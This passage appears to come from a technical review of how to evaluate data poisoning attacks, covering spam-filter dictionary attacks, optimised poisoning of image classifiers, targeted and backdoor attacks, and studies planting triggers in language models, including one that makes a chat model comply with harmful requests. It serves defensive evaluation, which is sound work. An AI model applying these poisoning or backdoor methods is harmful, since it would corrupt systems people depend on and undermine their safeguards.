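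Papers measure the share of poisoned samples against either the whole training set or the clean samples alone. Lu and colleagues divide by the number of clean samples, so their "3%" is 2.9% of the whole training set, and their "100%" is half of it. In general, a ratio *r* of poisoned to clean samples is a share of *r*/(1 + *r*) of the whole set.

The damage also depends on the size of the training set. When Lu and colleagues ran two older attacks on part of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 3% poison each time, the attacks did less damage as the training set grew. Many early results came from very small training sets. One attack on SVMs, for example, used 100 training images. An evaluator should therefore test poisoning attacks on the full training set that the classifier will have in use.

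### Poisoning a spam filter with a dictionary

SpamBayes is an open-source spam filter that gives each word a score, roughly the probability that an email containing it is spam. It combines the scores of an email's words into one number and uses two thresholds to label the email spam, legitimate or unsure. Nelson, Barreno and others attacked it in 2008, and Barreno and colleagues added tests of a defence in 2010.

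In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails that each contain a whole dictionary. The filter trains on these emails correctly labeled as spam, so the attacker doesn't need to control the labels. The filter then treats every word in the dictionary as more indicative of spam, including the words in ordinary correspondence.

A few emails are enough because many words are rare. Suppose an inbox has 1,000 emails, and "rehearsal" occurs in five legitimate emails and no spam. After ten dictionary emails arrive, 10 of the 15 emails containing the word are spam, so the proportion rises from 0% to 67%. For a word that occurs in 400 legitimate and 400 spam emails, the proportion rises only from 50% to 50.6%.

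The researchers built training inboxes of about 1,000 emails, half of them spam, from a public collection that includes mail from the energy company Enron. Attack emails made up 1% of the training data, or about ten messages. One version used the English dictionary of the Aspell spelling checker, and another used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The "optimal" version included every possible word, which is impractical for a real attacker but shows how much damage the attack could do.

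| Attack | Legitimate mail labelled legitimate | Legitimate mail labelled spam | Spam labelled spam | Average of the two correct rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 0.0% | 80% | 88.5% |
| Aspell | 66% | 12% | 98% | 82.0% |
| Usenet | 47% | 24% | 99% | 73.0% |
| Optimal | 4.6% | 83% | 100% | 52.3% |

The poisoned filter catches more spam because it is more likely to label almost any message as spam. This gain hides much of the harm in an overall score. With equal weight on both classes, the Aspell attack lowers accuracy by only 6.5 points, although the share of legitimate mail classified correctly falls by 31 points. On a test set that is 90% spam, accuracy would even rise, from 81.7% to 94.8%.

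The damage also depends on whether users read the mail that the filter labels "unsure". Under the Aspell attack, users who read it lose the 12% of legitimate emails labeled spam, while users who never read it lose about a third of their legitimate emails. Barreno and colleagues considered even a 10% false positive rate enough to make a filter unusable. The Usenet list does more damage than the Aspell list because it contains slang and common misspellings, which people also use in emails.

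The share of emails that are poisoned understates the size of this attack. If an ordinary email has 300 words, 990 of them contain 297,000 words, while ten emails with the Usenet list contain 900,000. The attacker then supplies 1% of the emails and 75% of the words. Excluding very long emails from training would stop this version of the attack, so the evaluator should report the maximum size of a poisoned email as well as the share of emails that are poisoned.

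### Blocking one chosen email

An attacker may instead want the filter to block one particular email, such as a customer's order to a competitor. Barreno and colleagues call this a focused attack. The attacker guesses some of the words in that future email and sends spam containing them. The scores of the guessed words usually rise a lot, and those of the other words fall slightly.

The next table gives the average results for 35 chosen emails, again with 1% of the training data under the attacker's control.

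| Share of the email's words guessed | Labelled legitimate | Labelled unsure | Labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0.0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 14% | 86% |

The attacker sends the same number of emails in every row, so the differences between rows come only from what the attacker knows. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, summarises the focused attack as preventing people from receiving specific emails 90% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the target email's words the attacker guessed and whether an "unsure" email counts as received. With only 35 target emails, each one accounts for almost three percentage points, so small differences between rows would mean little.

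Attackers can use the same idea against systems that write their own blocking rules. Barreno and colleagues describe an attack by Chung and Mok on Autograph, a program that generates rules for blocking computer worms. The attacker's computer first scans the network so that Autograph flags the computer as infected. It then sends traffic that imitates legitimate requests to a chosen service, and Autograph learns to block the legitimate requests. An evaluator would measure this attack by counting blocked requests to that service.

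### Why a defence can stop the dictionary and miss the chosen email

Barreno and colleagues tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which checks each new email before the filter learns from it. The defence trains one filter on a small sample of existing mail and a second filter on the same sample plus the new email. Both filters then classify a quiz set of emails with known labels. If the second filter makes substantially more errors on either spam or legitimate mail, the defence discards the new email.

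In the experiment, each sample and each quiz set had 100 emails, and the researchers averaged the effect over three pairs of sets. They set the limit for a substantial effect at three standard deviations below the median effect of 50 ordinary emails.

RONI discarded every dictionary email. Each one changes the scores of most words, so it causes errors throughout the quiz set. The effect is easy to see in the small sample because one dictionary email among 100 is the same share as ten among 1,000.

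RONI did much worse against focused attacks. It discarded only 7% of the attack emails when the attacker had guessed 10% of the chosen email's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed all of them. The chosen email has not arrived yet, so it cannot be in the quiz set, and the quiz emails may have few of its distinctive words. An attack email can therefore make the filter much less likely to label the chosen email legitimate without causing a noticeable number of quiz errors. When the attacker had guessed every word, RONI raised the share of chosen emails labelled legitimate from 0% to 21%, but 66% still went to spam.

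A larger random quiz set would make the estimate of average harm more precise, but it would still give little weight to one unusual future email. To catch a focused attack this way, the defender would need quiz emails similar to the one the attacker wants to block, but usually doesn't know which one that is.

RONI also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking. It discarded 2.8% of ordinary legitimate emails and 3.1% of ordinary spam. The share of legitimate mail labelled correctly fell from 97% to 95%, though the share of spam caught rose from 80% to 87%. Barreno and colleagues suspect that training on some ordinary emails hurts the filter more than it helps. Training took about 100 times as long in their unoptimised version. RONI might also reject the first examples of a new kind of spam.

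RONI removed all the dictionary emails, so the defended filter labelled 95% of legitimate mail correctly with or without that attack. The attack therefore caused no degradation, and the two-point loss came from the defence. An evaluator should report both figures, since users incur the defence's loss even when there is no attack.

### How much poison can defeat any learning algorithm

A better algorithm can reduce the damage from poison, but only up to a point. Barreno and colleagues cite a bound that Kearns and Li published in 1993. In general, an attacker can prevent any algorithm from reliably learning a rule with error *e* if the attacker controls a share *β* of the training data, where

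*β* ≥ *e* / (1 + *e*).

Suppose two possible rules for classifying email disagree on only one kind, which makes up 5% of natural mail. The first rule labels this kind spam, and the second labels it legitimate. An attacker controls 48 of 1,000 training emails and makes them all of this kind, with the wrong label. Of the other 952, about 48 are of this kind and have the right label.

The training set now contains 48 disputed emails with each label, whichever rule is true, so the algorithm cannot determine which rule is correct. If it picks the wrong one, it misclassifies 5% of natural mail. The two groups are equal in size when *β* = (1 − *β*) × *e*, which gives the bound. The attacker therefore needs *e* poisoned samples for every clean one.

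| Error the engineers want to reach | Share of training data that can prevent it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% |
| 5% | 4.76% |
| 10% | 9.09% |

If an attacker controls 1% of the training data, the bound rules out a guarantee of error below about 1%. This limit applies even to the best possible algorithm, and SpamBayes, which is not optimal, did far worse. Kearns and Li also assume the least favourable data and an attacker who can choose labels freely, so a good algorithm may do better on a particular data set. The bound therefore limits what engineers can guarantee for all data, but they still have to measure how their own classifier degrades.

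### Poisoning as a two-level optimisation problem

The best dictionary attack on SpamBayes is easy to work out, since adding a word to a spam email makes that word look more like spam. For most classifiers, the attacker has to search for the poison that will do the most harm after training. Lu and colleagues write this as

maximise *L*(*D*_val, *w*\*) over *D*_p, subject to *w*\* minimising *L*(*D*_tr ∪ *D*_p, *w*).

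Here *D*_tr is the clean training data, *D*_p is the poison, *D*_val is the validation data, *w* is the classifier's weights, and *L* is the loss. On the inner level, the engineers train the classifier to do well on the clean data and poison together. On the outer level, the attacker chooses the poison so that the trained classifier does badly on clean validation data. The attacker would have to train a classifier on the clean data plus a given choice of poison to find out exactly how harmful that choice is.

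The attacker can save work with gradients. A change to a poisoned image *x*_p affects the validation loss only through the trained weights, so

d*L*/d*x*_p = (d*L*/d*w*\*) × (d*w*\*/d*x*_p).

The first factor is easy to compute. The second describes how the result of training would change if the poisoned image changed slightly. For an SVM or logistic regression, the training problem is convex, and the attacker can derive this factor from the conditions the optimum must satisfy.

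That calculation involves a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column for every weight. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the full matrix would have over 100 trillion entries. Neural networks also have many solutions, and training stops near one of them without reaching an exact minimum. Attackers therefore approximate the calculation. The 2017 back-gradient attack traces the effect of the poison through a limited number of training steps. Lu and colleagues alternate between one update of the poison and 20 updates of the classifier, and estimate the effect of the matrix without constructing it.

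Their approximation is much faster. Against a convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, on MNIST, their attack took 75 hours and the back-gradient attack took 2,153. They also generate all the poisoned points together. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) describes the alternatives, in which the attacker optimises points one by one or in small batches, and each new point depends on those already added.

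Even against a simple classifier, an attacker may not find the best poison, because the outer problem can have many local optima. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) applies global optimisation to this problem and notes that an earlier attack came without proof that its poison was the best possible. For neural networks, *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) tests a new approximate method on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the search converged only if the attack and the classifier were both trained beforehand. A measured loss of accuracy is therefore usually only a lower limit on the loss that the best poison of the same size could cause.

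### Accuracy lost by SVMs and neural networks

An attacker can also mislabel some training samples at random, without optimising the attack. Khan and Abusaqer (2026) did this in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* with 8,000 training images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. A linear SVM lost 5.15 points of accuracy with 5% wrong labels, 6.60 points with 10% and 6.00 points with 20%. The slight recovery at 20% is probably noise, since the result comes from one run and 2,000 test images. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, never lost more than 0.70 points.

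Wrong labels can have little effect on a neural network's accuracy. In 2022 experiments by Lu and colleagues, adding 3% mislabelled images lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.16 points. On MNIST, even adding as many mislabelled images as clean ones lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by 0.07 points. Testing only wrong labels would therefore make these networks look almost immune to poisoning.

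Poisoned data does more damage when it is optimised. The next table compares the 2022 attack with a newer one from *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023). Both attacks added three poisoned images for every 100 clean ones, and the classifiers then trained from scratch.

| Data and classifier | Clean accuracy | Points lost, 2022 attack | Points lost, 2023 attack |
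|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.79 | 22.97 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 1.50 | 6.10 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 1.11 | 9.55 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 5.54 | 13.73 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.65% | 4.42 | 13.22 |

The newer attack, Gradient Canceling, starts from bad weights that the attacker makes by directly altering a trained model. It then searches for poison that makes training settle on those weights. For training to settle there, the poison must push the weights exactly as strongly as the clean data do, but in the opposite direction. The attacker can calculate both pushes without retraining the classifier each time, which makes the search much easier.

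Some of the extra damage comes from unrealistic images. When Lu and colleagues limited the poison on MNIST to the range of values found in the clean data, the accuracy loss fell from about 23 to 11.3 points for logistic regression and from 9.55 to 5.87 for the convolutional network. These restricted attacks were still considerably stronger than the 2022 attacks. An evaluator should apply the same checks to incoming data as the real training system, because a system that rejects impossible pixel values would not train on the unrestricted poison.

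The attacker in these experiments knew the training data, the type of classifier and how the engineers would train it. In the 2022 study, poison designed against logistic regression lowered that classifier's accuracy by 2.79 points but the convolutional network's by only 0.27. Poison designed against the convolutional network lowered the accuracy of all three MNIST classifiers by between 1.11 and 3.22 points. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) describes transferable poison of this kind as much harder to make than poison that changes a few chosen predictions, because it has to worsen the classifier's predictions in general.

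These losses were measured on small image classifiers in 2022 and 2023, so they are weak evidence about the much larger models of 2026.

### Why a small share often does modest harm

On CIFAR-10, the same type of network lost more than twice as much accuracy under one attack as under the other, with the same amount of poison. This suggests that the small losses in older papers are partly due to weak search.

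In 2023, Lu and colleagues also found a limit that better search cannot remove. Training can settle on a set of weights *w* only if the average gradients of the two parts of the data cancel:

*g*_clean(*w*) + *r* × *g*_poison(*w*) = 0,

where *r* is the ratio of poison to clean data. At weights that misclassify most clean data, the clean data push hard towards better ones. For logistic regression with two classes, a poisoned point can resist that push with a strength of at most about 0.28, measured along the direction of the weights, however extreme the point is. If the clean data push with a strength of 0.14, the attacker needs a ratio of at least 0.14 / 0.28 = 0.5, or one poisoned point for every two clean ones. With less poison than that, no choice of points can produce those weights.

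Ordinary least-squares regression, which predicts a number, has no such threshold. One poisoned point's effect on the fitted model grows without limit as the point becomes more extreme, so a tiny share of poisoned data can be enough.

For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues targeted weights that would lower accuracy by 21.69 points. They estimated that reproducing these weights would take 1.29 poisoned images for every clean one, yet their attack lowered accuracy by 13.73 points at a ratio of only 0.03. The estimated threshold applies only to the target weights, and training on less poison can still produce other weights that are nearly as bad. For neural networks, the estimate is also a practical guide rather than a proven minimum, which would be about a quarter of that ratio here.

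After that first loss, adding more poison did little further damage. The ResNet-18 lost 16.40 points at a ratio of 0.1 and 18.33 points when there was as much poison as clean data. A large network can probably fit many poisoned images as exceptions without changing its answers on clean ones. SpamBayes, by contrast, has only one score for each word, so a poisoned email that changes a word's score affects every later email containing that word.

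An attacker who can intervene during training is much more dangerous. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, reduced neural networks to the accuracy of random guessing with as little as 1% poisoned data. Their attacker sees the current weights at every training step and creates new poisoned data to suit them. If training makes 100 passes through 50,000 images, a 1% share allows about 500 new poisoned images per pass, or about 50,000 in total. In the retraining protocol, the attacker must choose about 500 images before training starts and cannot change them. The stronger attacker is plausible when outsiders contribute data during training, but much less so when a company collects a data set once and trains in private.

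Some training-time attacks need no poisoned data. In *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), the attacker changes only the order in which a network sees its training examples. Placing 75 chosen examples first reduced accuracy on MNIST from 92.96% to 91.95% after one pass through the data. Because the share of altered data is zero, the evaluator has to measure the attacker's budget another way, such as by the number of examples the attacker can move. The network kept learning after the first pass, so the evaluator also has to report accuracy at the end of training.

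## Training-data attacks that get chosen inputs accepted

An attacker who can tamper with training data may gain more by getting particular malicious inputs accepted than by making the classifier worse in general, because engineers are less likely to notice an attack if the classifier otherwise works normally. The poisoned data may teach the classifier to accept a whole class of inputs, such as every intrusion the attacker plans to attempt. In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to get one chosen input accepted. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned data teaches the classifier to accept any input that carries a trigger. Vassilev and colleagues list both targeted and backdoor poisoning as integrity violations.

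### Teaching a detector to accept intrusions

The third experiment in the 2014 paper by Biggio and colleagues concerns a program that looks for intrusions in network traffic. It learns only from normal packets and raises an alarm when a packet differs too much from them. Operators retrain it regularly on recent traffic, which they assume is normal once another tool has removed known intrusions. An attacker can therefore get packets into the training data by sending them while the operators are collecting it.

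The detector counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in a packet and ignores their order. An attacker can therefore make poison easily by shuffling the bytes of an intrusion packet. The shuffled packet is harmless, so it should get past the other tool, but it has the same features as the original.

The researchers trained the detector on 20,000 normal packets that a web server received on one day in 2006. They tested it on 20,000 normal packets from the next day and 205 malicious ones. They then added poison until it made up half of the training data. To create the poison, they copied the features of the test intrusions into the training set rather than building real packets. Copying test data this way would be a serious mistake in an ordinary evaluation, but here it simulates an attacker who prepares the detector to accept exactly the intrusions that will follow. The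 experiment doesn't show whether the detector would also accept other intrusions.

The classifier was a one-class SVM, which learns a boundary around the normal data. It measures the similarity of two packets, *x* and *x*′, with a radial basis function kernel:

*K*(*x*, *x*′) = exp(−*γ* × ‖*x* − *x*′‖²).

The similarity is 1 for identical features and falls toward 0 as they diverge, at a rate controlled by *γ*. A packet's score is a weighted sum of its similarities to training packets, and a low score raises an alarm.

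The performance measure was the same partial area under the ROC curve as in the spam experiment. On clean data, *γ* = 0.5 did slightly better than *γ* = 0.01, but it did worse once about 1% of the training data was poison. With *γ* = 0.01, performance stayed almost the same until the poison exceeded 30%, and then declined only slightly.

The shape of the score explains the difference. If two packets are at a squared distance of 10, their similarity is 0.90 with *γ* = 0.01 but only 0.007 with *γ* = 0.5. At the higher setting, each training packet creates a narrow peak in the score, and a poisoned packet creates one exactly where the intrusion will land. At 1% poison, the training set contains about 202 poisoned packets, roughly one for each of the 205 intrusions. At the lower setting, the score at any point depends on many packets, and the normal ones keep it low where the intrusions lie.

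This result still makes the lower setting look safer than it is, because the area under the curve measures only how well the detector ranks packets. The researchers configured the SVM to leave at most 1% of its training packets outside the boundary. If 30% of those packets are poison, at least 29 of every 30 poisoned packets must lie inside it. At the threshold learned in training, the detector would accept roughly 97% of the matching intrusions, whatever the value of *γ*. To benefit from the better ranking, operators would have to reset the threshold using traffic they know to be clean.

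### Targeted poisoning

Targeted poisoning aims at a single test input. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, describe an attacker who wants the trained classifier to give the input *x*_t a particular wrong label, *y*_p, and to leave all its other predictions unchanged. The attacker's problem is to

minimise *L*((*x*_t, *y*_p), *w*\*) over *D*_p, subject to *w*\* minimising *L*(*D*_c ∪ *D*_p, *w*).

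This is the same two-level problem as in attacks on overall accuracy, but the attacker now needs a low loss on one wrongly labelled input instead of a high loss on a whole validation set. Here *D*_c denotes the clean data that remain.

An early method for image classifiers, feature collision, avoids solving this problem directly. Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to label a particular photograph of an aeroplane "frog". The attacker takes an ordinary picture of a frog, *x*_b, and searches for an altered version *x* that minimises

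‖*φ*(*x*) − *φ*(*x*_t)‖² + *β* × ‖*x* − *x*_b‖².

The function *φ* gives the features a neural network computes from an image. The first term makes the altered picture resemble the aeroplane to the network, and the second keeps it looking like the original frog to people. *β* sets the balance between them. The picture keeps its correct label, "frog", which makes this a clean-label attack. A network trained on the picture learns to label that part of its feature space "frog", including the aeroplane that lies there.

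As with other targeted attacks, the evaluator needs many targets, but these attacks also require retraining the classifier for each one. Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the classifier outputs the label the attacker chose.

### Backdoors and the need for two numbers

To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger to some of the training data. The trigger may be a small patch in the corner of an image or an unusual phrase in a text. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker also changes the labels, for example by adding the patch to pictures of lorries and labelling them "cat". In a clean-label attack, the labels stay correct. The attacker later adds the trigger to any input they want classified as "cat", so they need to control both training data and test inputs.

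A good attack of this kind barely affects ordinary inputs, so the evaluator needs at least two numbers:

- clean accuracy, the share of inputs without the trigger that the classifier gets right;
- attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger that get the label the attacker wants.

*SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, defines the attacker's goal as good performance on both clean and triggered inputs.

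Both numbers need a control. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) computes them for the backdoored model and a matching clean one on the same triggered inputs, and treats the difference in success rates as the backdoor's effect. Without this comparison, the evaluator may attribute to the backdoor errors that occur because the trigger patch covers part of the object. If a clean classifier labels 6% of patched images "cat" and the backdoored one labels 91% "cat", the backdoor accounts for 85 percentage points.

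The test inputs should also exclude the attacker's target class. With ten equally common classes, a perfect clean classifier that ignores the patch would label a tenth of patched images "cat", because a tenth of them show cats.

*Thought-Transfer* (2026) attacks language models that reason step by step, and includes a control with clean training data. The attack's success rate rises from 0% in that control to over 80% when 2% of the training data is poisoned, while accuracy on standard benchmarks holds up.

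Overall clean accuracy can also hide a loss in particular classes. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about defences that remove a backdoor from a trained model. Researchers usually check that the repair preserves overall accuracy, but if one of ten equally common classes loses 10 points, overall accuracy falls by only 1 point. The evaluator should therefore also report accuracy for each class.

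Two conventions in this literature are easy to misread. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) calculates "accuracy drop" as the backdoored model's accuracy minus the clean model's, so a loss is negative. In backdoor benchmarks, "robust accuracy" usually means the share of triggered inputs that still get their true label, with no search for the worst permitted alteration.

### What uniform tests did to published success rates

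By 2020, several papers had reported high success rates for targeted poisoning and backdoors, but they had used different networks, training methods and limits on the poison. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020; conference version 2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues recreated four attacks in settings close to the original ones, then changed one part of each setting at a time, with 100 trials per test.

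The attacks tested include feature collision and the convex polytope attack, which surrounds the target with several poisoned images in feature space. The clean-label backdoor alters images to make them hard to classify and then adds a visible patch, so that the network learns to rely on the patch. The hidden-trigger backdoor makes ordinary-looking images that the network represents much like patched ones, so the poisoned images don't show the patch.

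All four attacks almost always failed in the final benchmark, where networks trained on CIFAR-10 from random starting weights.

| Attack | Close to original setting | With a ResNet-18 | With changes of at most 8/255 | Benchmark, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 4% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 88% | 80% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 80% | 10% | 1.0% |
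| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 18% | 59% | 2.7% |

The second and third columns of percentages each change one thing from the original setting. The convex polytope attack had already used a ResNet-18, so its rate stayed at 88%. Using a standard optimiser and randomly flipping and cropping the training images, both ordinary practice, cut success from 86% to 1% for the clean-label backdoor and from 69% to 11% for the hidden-trigger backdoor.

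In the benchmark, the attacker could add 500 poisoned images to a training set of 50,000 and change each colour value by at most 8/255. Every attack used the same randomly chosen targets. Each network had only 100 trials and few of them succeeded, so success rates between 0.7% and 2.7% are too close to rank the attacks.

The benchmark was harder for some attacks than for others. Feature collision and convex polytope were designed for transfer learning, in which engineers adapt a network already trained on other data to a new task. In the benchmark's transfer-learning test, when the attacker knew the network, these two attacks succeeded in 16% to 33% of trials. The range is wide partly because the paper's main text and appendix give different figures.

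Some newer attacks did better. When networks were trained from scratch, Witches' Brew, a targeted attack, succeeded in 26% of trials overall, with rates of 45% for the type of network the attacker knew and 25% and 8% for two other types. In transfer learning, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 85% of trials when the attacker knew the network, but in 8.5% when the network was a different type. The benchmark therefore showed that published success rates depended heavily on experimental settings, but it did not show that poisoning was harmless.

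The researchers also found that feature collision depended on the exact target image. Mirroring the photograph at test time cut success from 92% to 7%. An attacker who wants a camera to overlook a particular car can't usually know the exact image in advance, so an evaluator should test several photographs of the same object. For backdoors, the evaluator should report the trigger size, because enlarging the hidden-trigger patch from 3 × 3 to 8 × 8 pixels raised success from 20% to 69%.

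### What newer tests show

Xu and colleagues returned to this benchmark in a study last revised in September 2026. They tested gradient matching, the method behind Witches' Brew. It alters the poisoned images so that training on them shifts the network's weights in roughly the same direction as training on the target with the wrong label would.

Xu and colleagues attacked 100 pictures of aeroplanes, trying each of the nine wrong labels, with 1% of the training data poisoned and eight trials per attack. On average, 78.94% of trials succeeded. This average describes few of the targets well, because 58.67% of the 900 attacks succeeded every time, while 17.44% succeeded in less than 40% of their trials. The average is also hard to compare with the 45% from the earlier benchmark, because Xu and colleagues trained their networks for 40 epochs instead of 200 and attacked only aeroplanes.

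They could partly predict which targets would be hard without running an attack. They trained 100 clean networks from different random starting weights and recorded how often each network classified a picture correctly during training:

*EPA* = (1/(*M* × *N*)) × Σ_m Σ_n **1**[*f*_m,n(*x*_t) = *y*_t].

*M* is the number of networks, *N* is the number of epochs, and *f*_m,n is network *m* after epoch *n*. Average attack success was as low as 47.28% for some target classes when pictures had a high score, compared with 93.83% when pictures had a low score.

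Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge attacks by the hardest targets. That makes sense if the attacker needs one particular input accepted. But an attacker who can use any of several inputs will choose an easy one, so the worst case for a defender is the easiest target. The evaluator should therefore report the whole distribution of success rates across targets. Low-scoring pictures also need a control network trained without poison, because such networks already misclassify them often and may sometimes give them the attacker's label.

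Backdoor research now covers much smaller amounts of poison and more kinds of model. *The Eminence in Shadow* uses a default poison rate of 0.01%, which is five of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and a hundredth of what the 2021 benchmark allowed. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) builds on BackdoorLLM, a language-model benchmark with more than 200 experimental settings, eight kinds of attack and six model architectures. Despite common benchmarks, papers on backdoor defences still differ substantially in their protocols, metrics and threat models, according to *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*.

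### Whether to count the poison or give its share

Most papers on poisoning give the attack budget as a share of the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues argued that this is a poor basis for comparison. They kept the share at 1% and increased the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while that of the clean-label backdoor attack rose from 6% to 92%.

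An attack's success rate can also vary with the size of the training set, even when the number of poisoned images is fixed. In the benchmark's transfer-learning setting, feature collision with 100 poisoned images succeeded in 59% of trials when the training set had 2,500 images, but in only 23% when it had 10,000. The additional clean images appear to have weakened the attack.

Experiments on language models gave a different result. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish.

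Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained with 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack was no weaker when their share was more than twenty times smaller.

A simple spam filter shows how this can happen. Suppose an attacker gets ten emails containing an invented word into the training data, all labelled legitimate. No ordinary email contains the word, so every training email containing it is labelled legitimate, whether the filter trains on 1,000 emails or a million. Suppose instead that the attacker uses the word "watch", which occurs in 5% of ordinary training emails, all of them spam. The ten poisoned emails then make up 17% of the emails containing "watch" if there are 1,000 ordinary emails, but only 0.02% if there are a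 million. Adding clean data therefore dilutes an attack only if that data includes examples that contradict the poisoned ones.

This is only an analogy for a language model, but it fits the 2021 results for feature collision, where clean pictures of aeroplanes make the classifier less likely to label the target "frog".

### Which language-model results bear on classifiers

In the gibberish experiment, the model generated text rather than sorting inputs into classes, so the result has no false negative rate. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it increased perplexity, roughly how unpredictable the text is, by more than 50.

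Another experiment trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after the trigger. The success rate was the share of triggered texts in which the language changed. The model was generating text, so this rate is not a classifier's score, although it resembles one.

The fine-tuning experiment is closer to classification because the model either refuses or complies with each request. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. Compliance with a harmful request corresponds to a false negative. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

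The experiment shows that harmless requests barely dilute the attack, but it did not test what happens when refusals greatly outnumber the poison. For every poisoned example, the training set contained one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The rest of the clean data consisted of harmless requests. Poison therefore always made up half of the harmful examples, even when it was a tiny share of the whole set. An evaluator who tests a spam filter or a guardrail should vary the number of clean malicious examples separately from the number of harmless ones.

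Souly and colleagues also reported a third number, near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaved normally when given phrases that resembled the trigger. Neither clean accuracy nor attack success rate would show whether a backdoor also responds to similar phrases, which makes it easier to discover by accident. In the fine-tuning experiment, both clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy stayed high.

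An evaluator should measure an attack's success both immediately after poisoning and on the finished model, because later training can weaken or remove a backdoor. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and in the researchers' tests, backdoors planted during pretraining did not survive later training as a chat assistant. Some earlier work with larger models, however, found backdoors that persisted.

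### When the share still matters

Later results don't support a single rule for how much poisoned data an attack needs. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied backdoors in small add-on modules for language models. A reliable backdoor took at least 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but only 15 in one with 7 billion. The comparison covers two models from one family and few repeated runs, but it suggests that a larger model can be easier to poison. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that the success of a different attack depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number.

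The share is also a natural measure when the attacker wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned language models with clean ones of the same design, training length and schedule. They found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed

Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*,

where *ε* is the share of poison and *C* and *a* are fitted numbers. If *a* is 2, doubling the share quadruples the damage. Their theory predicts this value for a smooth learning problem, because a small share of poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to *ε*, and the loss is flat around its minimum. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time, so a curve fitted to one model can't safely predict the damage to another.

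Evaluators should measure the poison that the classifier trains on, whichever unit they use. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) considers molecule classifiers whose operators reject chemically impossible training data. It distinguishes the number of poisoned records the attacker submits from the share that passes this check. If an attacker submits 100 records and 40 pass, a failed attack shows only that 40 were not enough. Evaluators should report both counts, along with the size of the training set and the number of clean examples that contradict the poison.

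## Checking that the simulated attack was strong enough

When a simulated attack fails, the evaluator learns only that this attack failed. Another attack with the same budget might succeed. The measured degradation is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case degradation, which is the largest that any attack within the budget could cause. An upper bound requires a certificate, a proof that no attack within the budget can change a prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which such a proof exists. Together the two bounds give

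clean − attacked accuracy ≤ worst-case degradation ≤ clean − certified accuracy.

Suppose a classifier gets 90% of test images right without an attack and 70% under the strongest attack tried, and its certified accuracy is 55%. The worst-case degradation is then between 20 and 35 points. A better attack could raise the lower bound, and a better proof could reduce the upper bound. Most classifiers have no useful certificate, so the evaluator has only the lower bound, which can be far too low if the attack is poorly designed.

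### How a weak attack makes a classifier look robust

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) re-examined seven published defences for image classifiers. They repeated each original attack on 100 test images, worked out what had gone wrong, and repaired the attack without changing its budget.

| Defence | Main faults in the original attack | Robust accuracy, original attack | Robust accuracy, repaired attack |
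|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradient rounds to zero | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Erratic loss, wrong image returned, too few steps | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Randomness, wrong image returned, too few steps | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Too few steps | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | Tiny gradients, too few steps | 77% | 1% |
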